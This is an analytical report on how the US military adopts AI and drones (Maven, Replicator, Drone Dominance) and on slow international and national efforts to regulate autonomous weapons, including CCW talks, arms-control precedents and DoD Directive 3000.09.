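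Rounded figures for Maven's user numbers show no jump in growth during the Iran war, although Mazol explained the growth by saying that the war had begun and that "everybody wants this" after seeing what Maven can do. The number of users grew about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January 2026 and roughly doubled in the eight months after it, which included the war. Palantir says the total had already been doubling every six months for more than two years. The war may have kept that growth going or made existing users rely on Maven more. Much of the demand probably came from commanders who saw other commands using it, as in Bass's model of how products spread. NATO signed a contract for its own version in March 2025.

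Maven's use against Iran was not a response to Iranian AI either. Software that finds missile launchers faster is useful against any enemy that has them, including one with no AI.

Rivalry is easier to see in decisions about funding AI or slowing its development. Graham reports that when others called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Fear of China may help explain why the Pentagon kept paying for Maven through the years when it had few users. If so, rivalry helps explain why the software was ready, while its usefulness in war and the example of other commands explain why so many people began to use it.

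## Why adoption inside the US military is often slow

Maven and GenAI.mil are software, so staff could start using them without waiting for hardware to be built. The US military has had much more trouble adopting drones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used drones as a case study of military AI for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026. Steckler concludes that American military AI is still far from transformative and mostly helps people sort data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

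Steckler draws on personal experience and on interviews with officials, Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers and academics. The endnotes cite only seven interviewees, and most of the cases are programmes that went badly, so the study is better evidence of how adoption goes wrong than of how often it does. Software also probably faces fewer obstacles than autonomous drones, which Steckler considers one of the hardest uses of military AI.

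### Eight barriers with four causes

Steckler describes eight overlapping barriers. Two of them, technical problems and weak industry, mean the right drones do not yet exist in large numbers. The best image-recognition models that fit on a small onboard computer perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. American rules also restrict Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer said this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". Builders of uncrewed boats compete with AI companies for engines, because data centres use the same ones in their generators.

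Bureaucracy and politics slow adoption because the Pentagon spends public money. Each cost overrun or failed programme has led to more rules, and Congress can refuse to let the military drop old equipment. The Air Force tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and buy one better suited to jamming. Congressional committees repeatedly blocked this because they were dissatisfied with the plans to replace it.

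Military culture and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing units also slow adoption. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms". In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

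The US military deliberately slows adoption through testing and human oversight. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, a delay that a faster drone would not have shortened.

### Replicator

Several of these barriers affected Replicator, a programme that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. Hicks promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The aim was to overcome China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces", according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Officials had also learned from Ukraine's use of drones, but Replicator was much more clearly a response to a rival than Maven or GenAI.mil. By its August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered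 only hundreds of systems. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Hicks paid for Replicator from the armed services' existing budgets, hoping to move faster without creating "new bureaucracy". Two officials who worked on the programme told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles contributed heavily to the shortfall. Because the money came through the services, they could insist on their usual contracting methods. A committee of the services also chose the weapons.

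Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which had struggled against Russian jamming and cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Even after choosing the Switchblade, the Pentagon split responsibility for it between one office for the aircraft and another for its munition.

Money alone probably does not explain the result. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon asked to move $300 million to Replicator for fiscal 2023 and secured another $200 million for 2024. If it got both sums, it had enough to buy 5,000 Switchblades. Boats, software and other drones took some of the money, but the choice of weapons mattered too. Responsible Statecraft, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says some systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow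 to make in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones.

Hicks has defended the decision to use existing budgets, explaining with Sherman in *Move Fast and Scale* that planning, budgeting and appropriating money normally takes two years. Congress often misses its own deadline and passes a temporary measure that largely freezes spending at its previous level. By 2023 the Pentagon had spent nearly five of the previous twelve years under such measures. Most of the members of Congress who control appropriations had also refused to give the Pentagon more flexibility, and advisers warned that Congress would not reconsider until the department had made full use of its existing powers. This explains well why Hicks used the services' money. It also supports Steckler's account, since the quickest source of money left the services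 in control.

People who ran Replicator judged it more favourably than outsiders did. In January 2025 senior officials told Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, that it was on schedule. That August its former director, T.S. Allen, said "mission accomplished", although Allen also said the team had delivered hundreds of drones (Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Allen told MeriTalk that one Army brigade had gone from having no modern drones to counting them among its most lethal weapons. Allen added that the military probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered. Hicks and Sherman say the initiative was never only about buying drones, which may be true, but it missed its public promise to deliver a set number by a set date.

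### Drone Dominance and a new command

In its next large programme, Drone Dominance, the Pentagon buys simpler weapons. Military operators fly competing manufacturers' small attack drones in trials, and the winners receive orders. The Pentagon aims to buy more than 200,000 drones through the programme by 2027.

The eleven winners of the first trials, which ended in March 2026, received orders for 22,320 FPV drones. They were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that more than five months later, they had delivered 13,440, or 60%, and only three companies had finished. Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. Roblin thinks a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China probably caused the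 delay. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so the 13,440 delivered would last its army about a day and a half.

Drones performed better in the second trials, in September. All eleven designs that operators tested at long range flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones had managed 10 kilometres in the first trials. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the new winners. Harper puts the first round's orders at about 30,000, which may include later purchases. Even counting all 30,000, the two rounds add up to less than half of the target.

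Drone Dominance has delivered far more in five months than Replicator did in two years. Part of the improvement comes from an easier goal, because Replicator promised autonomous systems, while Drone Dominance supplies FPV drones that pilots steer.

American forces in the Middle East have received equipment faster. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 "unmanned systems and counter-drone capabilities" that year, costing about $782 million. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, just over 1,300 were attack drones, and about 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The announcement is therefore much better evidence that a military under attack can buy protection quickly than that it has adopted autonomous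 weapons on a large scale.

Organisational changes have come later than the equipment. Steckler found that Replicator brought no new doctrine, so units received drones without guidance on how to fight with them. In September 2026 the Navy created a centre to work out how to use its uncrewed systems in battle (Harper (2026), in *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). Five days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and new military career paths for people who work with drones. The command needs legislation from Congress, and its target date is October 2027, more than four years after Hicks announced Replicator (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

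### Shadow drones and Apache helicopters

An armed force can use a new tool for years without changing how it fights. In 2006, Task Force ODIN, an American unit in Iraq, paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander said missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the aircraft worked alone. The task force experimented constantly and chose its mix of aircraft to suit each mission.

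In 2014 the Army tried to make pairing helicopters with drones routine by putting Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. It needed a stopgap for a scout helicopter it was retiring, and it chose the Shadow partly because the drone was familiar. The Shadows were supposed to scout and mark targets for the Apache pilots. One officer described the goal as moving Shadow operators towards "a gun pilot mentality", but there was no plan to change how the Apache pilots thought.

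The partnership worked badly. Shadows took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Pilots who were already busy also had to deal with faults in the connection between the two aircraft. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units had seen the drone as a "valued asset" for surveillance, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war.

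The Army nevertheless kept the pairing until 2025. Officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to say that the pairing had failed. Steckler's own squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that the pairing would end, the Army was still publishing papers praising it.

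Judged by the number of units that had Shadows, adoption would have looked successful. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, it was adoption with very little diffusion, as when factories used an electric motor to turn their old shafts. But the Shadow was also the wrong drone for the job, so it is unclear from this case whether a better one would have changed how Apache units fought or would have met the same resistance.

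The Navy had a similar experience with a planned drone that would take off from aircraft carriers to watch and attack distant targets. It became the MQ-25 Stingray, a tanker that refuels other aircraft. Hicks and Sherman recall that many people blamed cultural resistance for the change, though they accept that it may have been the right decision. The change fits Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, because a tanker helps pilots do their existing job, while an attack drone could take that job from them.

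### Fire Scout and the time spent on testing

Adoption can also be slow after a fast contract. An urgent request from American forces in 2011 led the Navy to order the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for surveillance and targeting. Northrop Grumman won a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

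Steckler cites the six years spent testing the Fire Scout helicopter to show how long testing can take, but engineers were still developing it during that time, so testing did not cause the whole delay. The later accidents also make it doubtful that an earlier start would have helped. Tests of THAAD, a missile defence system, revealed problems that haste had caused. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had led to years of failed tests.

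| Programme | Starting point | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | Contract, 1992 | First system in service, 2008 | 16 years |
| Fire Scout MQ-8C | Contract, 2012 | Cleared for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
| Replicator | Announcement, August 2023 | Hundreds delivered, not thousands, August 2025 | 2 years |
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract, summer 2025 | Used in combat, 2026 | under 1 year |
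| Drone Dominance, first round | End of trials, March 2026 | 60% of orders delivered, August 2026 | 5 months |

The shortest adoption times are for cheap, expendable drones. Steckler recommends matching the amount of testing to the weapon's complexity. Soldiers can try out simple drones in the field, as Ukrainian units do, while complicated aircraft may need years of evaluation. For that reason, the study criticises the Pentagon's recent cuts to its testing office.

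### Barriers that firms share

Large companies have most of these problems too. Old equipment still works, staff distrust new software, and managers buy tools without changing anyone's job. In 2024 an Army project manager said the service's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled, which makes it hard to train AI on. Testing also slows civilian products whose mistakes can kill people. Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has checked, and they still sometimes need advice from remote staff.

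Other barriers are specific to armed forces or much stronger there. The US military may need Congress's permission to retire old equipment, and it has to decide who can authorise a killing. In peacetime, it also learns much later than a company would whether a new tool works. No start-up can replace the US Army, so it does not risk losing its place to a newer rival as a slow company does.

The restrictions on Chinese parts show that rivalry can slow adoption. The United States wants large numbers of drones partly because it fears China, but the same fear makes it unwilling to use Chinese components, which are the cheapest and most plentiful. American companies therefore have to wait for non-Chinese suppliers that barely exist, while Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones a year with Chinese parts.

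### Would a major war remove the barriers?

Steckler predicts that a total war against an opponent as strong as China would remove most of the barriers to adoption. Political objections would disappear first and paperwork soon after. Commanders would keep using familiar weapons until losses changed their minds. Testing would become faster, but soldiers would still need some assurance that their own weapons would not kill them. Shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would continue because new factories and mines take years to build.

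Some history suggests that governments move faster once war begins. The United States created a War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, with sweeping powers to redirect industry. Ukraine cut its approval times only after the full-scale invasion. But speed also caused losses in the Second World War. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more of the planes than enemy fire did.

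Smaller wars have had less effect. Steckler notes that hundreds of American soldiers and marines died because of delays in supplying mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan. Hicks and Sherman count the same vehicles as a success because the Pentagon delivered tens of thousands of them after Robert Gates, the defence secretary, took personal charge. Casualties among their occupants were about 75% lower than in Humvees. The two accounts are compatible, since Gates took office more than three years after the invasion of Iraq and the war alone had not been enough to overcome the delays. The programme also had an almost unlimited budget and used proven technology, which would not be true of autonomous drones.

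The war against Iran is a more recent, partial test of Steckler's expectation that attitudes and procedures will change before industry does, and the results roughly fit. The Pentagon had turned down Ukraine's offer of help against Iranian drones, then asked for that help once it was fighting them. It also sent thousands of defences to the region within months. Meanwhile, the Drone Dominance orders ran late because companies could not get parts.

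The prediction is plausible, but removing "most barriers" may not be enough, because a shortage of motors alone can stop production. Steckler accepts that the United States might not have time to adjust after such a war began.

### Do other militaries face the same obstacles?

Slow procurement is also a problem in Britain, where the minister for defence readiness, Luke Pollard, has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two, according to Ruzic. China is harder to judge, but Ruzic argues that its military faces fewer institutional obstacles because the state sets common technical standards, directs industry and has regular channels for bringing commercial AI into the armed forces. Chinese leaders also do not have to win over an independent legislature.

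However, Ruzic acknowledges inferring this account from outside indicators, since China's institutions are opaque to foreigners. The indicators include official policy papers and exercises, such as a March 2026 demonstration of a swarm of uncrewed boats near Zhuhai. An American analyst who had seen only Replicator's announcement and a few filmed tests might have judged the Pentagon just as favourably. Ruzic also cites a Chinese military writer, Wang Ronghui, who wants to exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review. Wang's articles are evidence that some Chinese strategists see American caution as a weakness, but not that Chinese commanders decide faster.

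China shows some signs of trouble too. In CSET's study of contracts, state-owned groups still led the military AI work despite years of official encouragement for newer companies. Li Shangfu, who once ran the department that buys the military's equipment, became defence minister in 2023 and lost the post within months. The Communist Party expelled him for bribery in 2024. China also has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have even less recent combat experience than American ones to help them judge whether new weapons work. China has a clear advantage in making small drones, since its companies hold over 80% of the world market, but it is unknown whether its army can reorganise around them any faster than the American one.

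## How long international rules have taken

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, think governments are running out of time to agree on rules. In August 2026 they said that weapons technology was developing at "record speed" and that the gap between it and regulation had widened, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Governments should have more time if armed forces adopt AI slowly.

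An arms race can outpace governance in several ways. Weapons can change before states agree on any rules. States can also agree on rules that soon become obsolete because armies adopt weapons the rules don't cover. Even timely, well-worded rules may constrain nobody if states can't tell whether their rivals obey them or can't respond to violations. Faster diplomacy would help with late rules but would not make rules easier to check.

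### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Members can add protocols to the 1980 convention, each banning or restricting a kind of weapon, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003. The CCW had gone about ten years without a new protocol before it took up autonomous weapons, so an AI arms race can't be the only reason it is slow.

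| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Informal talks on autonomous weapons begin |
| November 2017 | A group of government experts meets for the first time |
| November 2019 | Members endorse 11 non-binding guiding principles |
| December 2021 | The Sixth Review Conference ends without a decision to negotiate |
| November 2023 | Members ask the experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2026 |
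| 4 September 2026 | The experts agree on the elements |
| 21 November 2026 | The Seventh Review Conference gives the experts two more years to draft an instrument |

Autonomous weapons were already appearing during the talks. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* (2021), published by the British campaign group Article 36, cites a report of weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. In October 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023), a deadline governments have now missed.

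From 2024 to 2026 the experts held 30 days of formal meetings. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result to a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which they hope will "withstand the test of time". They also agreed that existing law applies to these weapons, that people must exercise control and judgement to keep their use lawful, and that states should take measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

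Reaching consensus required concessions. Brazil complained that the final text left out the need for these weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable, which every earlier draft had included. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the coming conference, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November (The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026)). The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. JURIST reports that members will decide only then whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding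 framework.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. That description has some merit, since the experts' previous task was only to list what an instrument might contain. But any member can still refuse a binding text in 2028. Even if none does, a CCW protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force, and at that pace a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in 2031.

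### Who wants what

The United States told the September meeting that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. It proposed more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. At the November conference, it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

Russia sees no convincing reason for any new restrictions. It told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages from the standpoint of the laws of war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also wants the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions" and opposes moving the subject out of the CCW, where it can veto decisions.

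China said much less. It supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. But in a 2022 paper it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways people do not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict China very little.

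Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Panama doubted that more discussion without a negotiating mandate was worth the cost, and suggested that any group without one should meet for at most five days.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban two types of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operator can't predict and those that target people (JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026)). Before the conference, the ICRC (2026) published a paper asking states to start negotiating a protocol there. Afterwards, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

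Most governments say they want negotiations. On 29 October 2026, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states voted for a resolution calling on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Figures for the early votes come from the UN and from *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

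| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

These totals have barely changed, but the resolution's request has become stronger. In 2023 it asked only for states' views and a report. The votes make support for binding rules look broader than it is, because an "instrument" could be voluntary. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

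Rivalry does not fully explain opposition to binding rules. The United States already regarded China as its main competitor when it voted for the 2023 resolution, but it voted against the 2026 one. It also supported a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed it in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected that the text could lead towards global governance of the technology. A new administration's dislike of international regulation explains the timing of these changes better than anything China did. Rivalry may still explain why several large arms producers resist limits whoever is in office.

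### Declarations on military AI

Governments have agreed on non-binding declarations much more quickly. In February 2023 about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI. The United States also issued its own declaration there, which asks states to use military AI lawfully and to ensure their defence personnel can audit how developers built a system and what data they used. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026) lists Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and all the EU states among the signatories.

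Support has since weakened. About 60 governments, this time without China, endorsed a document at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the two largest military powers, the United States and China, did not. The fact that neither signed is stronger evidence of weakening support than the drop in signatures, which may overstate the change because the documents differ and governments can add their names later.

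The United States and China have made one relevant commitment to each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set out no way to check that either country does so.

### Twelve approvals between two meetings

The experts plan to meet in March and August 2027, about 25 weeks apart. Ukraine can approve a new uncrewed system in as little as two weeks, so it could approve twelve, one after another, between the meetings.

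That ratio is a poor measure of diplomacy's prospects, because rules need not change as fast as drones do. Most new drones raise no new legal question. A pilot still chooses the target whether the drone switches radio channels, trails an optical fibre or steers itself over the last stretch. A rule that a person must choose each target would permit all of these drones without being reworded.

The same rule would forbid a drone that searches for and selects targets without an operator, which some Russian designs can reportedly do. This may be the only major change to drones in nearly five years of full-scale war that such a rule would need to address. Diplomats had been discussing this capability for almost eight years before the war began, so the delay came from disagreement rather than from recognizing the issue too late.

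General wording only partly solves the problem of speed. A software update could turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that doesn't. The United States and France said in September that the experts had not settled when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. If engineers change the software every few weeks, the lawyers and testers who apply the rule will have to keep up, even if diplomats don't have to rewrite it.

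A fairer comparison is with the time armies take to adopt new kinds of weapon, which has been roughly two to three and a half years in Ukraine. The Geneva talks have lasted twelve and a half years, long enough for three to six such changes in a row. The talks are slow by this standard too, but the gap is much smaller than the twelve approvals suggest.

### Four earlier agreements

States have sometimes agreed on arms control much faster:

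| Agreement | Formal talks | Time from the weapon's arrival to binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 12 weeks | 17 years from the launch of HMS Dreadnought |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 2½ years | about 10 years from the start of work on Moscow's defences |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | under 2 years | in force before armies used the weapons widely |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | 14 months | over 50 years from mass use in the Second World War |
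| Autonomous weapons | 12½ years so far | no specific binding rules yet |

The length of formal talks is a poor measure of the governance lag. The landmine treaty took 14 months to negotiate, but armies had been laying mines on a huge scale for half a century. Formal talks also tend to be short when governments have already done much of their arguing. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, nine years before the CCW adopted one.

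The Washington conference opened in November 1921 with an American offer to scrap 30 large warships. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, also named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped. The First World War had left governments short of money, and Congress did not want to pay for the fleet the US Navy had planned. The resulting treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage in battleships and Japan three fifths as much, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, in yards that foreigners could watch.

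Navies soon began to compete in cruisers. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built many at the maximum size until another treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the Washington limits ended in 1936. The treaty had stopped the race in battleships for well over a decade, but some of the competition had moved to cruisers.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. Both had reason to doubt that missile defences could keep up with the other side's warheads. Each could check on the other by satellite, because the defences needed enormous radars that took years to build. The treaty also barred them from interfering with each other's satellites. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government did not admit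 the violation until 1989, so even excellent verification did not bring quick compliance. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from smaller states.

Blinding lasers were easier to give up. Few armies had them, and the idea of deliberately blinding soldiers caused revulsion. The protocol also bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use more useful ones to measure distances and mark targets. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban only weeks before the CCW adopted the protocol. The protocol has no inspection system, but states have had little reason to cheat.

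The landmine treaty came about because supporters of a ban took the negotiations outside the CCW. In May 1996 CCW members agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 of them did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. The governments that backed the ban had the support of public opinion and a large campaign, and most of their armies could manage without the weapon.

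### Leaving the consensus forum

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider doing the same for autonomous weapons. The president of the ICRC has argued that recent treaties on the conduct of war have saved lives and influenced arms manufacturers even where some states have not ratified them. That is plausible for landmines, because many countries outside the treaty stopped exporting them and the United States largely stopped using them for many years.

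South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the talks between several forums. Singapore added that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons did not join. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons supports Singapore's point. More than 120 states adopted it at a UN conference, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The landmine precedent has also weakened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Their armies had managed without mines while an invasion seemed unlikely. A treaty on autonomous weapons among states that feel safe could fail in the same way. Its members would probably give up more by obeying it, because autonomy is useful in many more kinds of fighting than mines are.

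### Military value and verification

States have accepted limits on valuable weapons, such as battleships and missile defences, when they could check each other's compliance. They have accepted limits without inspection when they had little use for the weapon. Autonomous weapons are militarily valuable and hard for other states to monitor, which makes them harder to control than any of the four precedents.

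Autonomy helps drones withstand jamming and may let a country short of soldiers operate more weapons. A government that gave up autonomy while its enemy kept it could lose a war as a result, which was never a serious risk with blinding lasers.

Satellite images can't show whether a drone is allowed to choose its own target, because the same aircraft can operate with or without a pilot's approval, depending on a software setting. Inspectors could read the code, but it might also show them how to defeat the weapon, and engineers could install a different version after the inspection. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a computer capable of selecting targets, but not whether a person approved a particular strike.

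Secure records of who authorised each attack would help investigators, but a state would have strong reasons to refuse to hand them over in wartime. Large uncrewed ships and jets are easier to count, so states could limit their numbers much as they once limited battleships. Small drones are too numerous for this, and factories can switch quickly between civilian and military models.

These difficulties affect some proposals more than others. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still let armies use autonomy against tanks, radars and incoming missiles. Like the laser protocol, it would ban one use of a technology and allow others. But armies would be giving up much more than they did under that protocol, because attacks on individual soldiers are a large part of what drones do in Ukraine.

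Governments may agree more easily to keep humans in control of nuclear launches than to ban autonomous drones. They would give up less, because they already have strong reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. But outsiders cannot verify that a state is keeping such a commitment, and a state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might see an advantage in automating its response. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for that purpose in the 1980s.

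## Controls within states and companies

No treaty yet specifically restricts autonomous weapons, so the limits on military AI come mostly from national law, armed forces' own rules and the companies that supply them. Civilian AI has separate laws and regulators, and if those are also years behind the technology, slow regulation is not unique to weapons.

### Reviews of new weapons

A 1977 treaty added to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon. Lawyers ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target. The United States never ratified the 1977 treaty, but it has carried out such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). The lawyers decide only whether armed forces could use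 the weapon lawfully, so commanders still have to judge whether each attack is lawful.

Some autonomous weapons need further approval under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz gives the example of a commander who authorises an attack and an operator who launches a missile, which then finds an enemy aircraft by itself. Both people have exercised judgement, although nobody can call the missile back.

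A company that wants to sell the Army a drone that searches for tanks and attacks them without an operator can build and test prototypes without special permission. Before formal development starts, three officials must approve the drone: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The drone needs a second approval before units can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. If the military need is urgent, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Non-lethal weapons and those that defend bases and ships, such as the Close-In Weapon System, are exempt from review.

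It is hard to say how much this process restrains anyone. Shortly before the 2023 update, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The Pentagon has since refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)). Nobody used the procedure for a decade, so it can't have delayed many weapons directly. Horowitz thinks it did so indirectly, because many officials wrongly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons and were reluctant to propose any. Human Rights Watch (2023), by contrast, considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers, partly because it does not bind other agencies, such as the CIA.

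Targeting software mostly falls outside the directive, since programs like Maven only make recommendations. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The school strike in Minab strengthens that argument, since a program can contribute to a deadly mistake without firing anything. But a review of the software might not have caught an outdated database entry.

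### The directive in late 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but Wood and Hamilton still described the existing review process as current on 23 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version of the directive since.

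In his memorandum, Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. He also calls for rigorous testing and a dedicated AI test range. The Pentagon could therefore comply by removing safeguards or by improving them. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours tightening the definitions and leaving most of the policy unchanged.

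Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to warn against a rushed rewrite. Gallego (2026) was worried about friendly fire, civilian deaths and American bases abroad. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, whose government might then restrict American forces. On this argument, haste could weaken the United States against its rivals.

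### Cuts to the testing office

All these reviews depend on knowing what a weapon does. Engineers first check that it meets its specifications. Ordinary troops then use it under realistic conditions, a stage called operational testing. In 1983, Congress created an independent office to oversee this testing because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office's director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary.

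In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts of about 74% to the office's staff and 80% to its budget, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and slowed the delivery of weapons.

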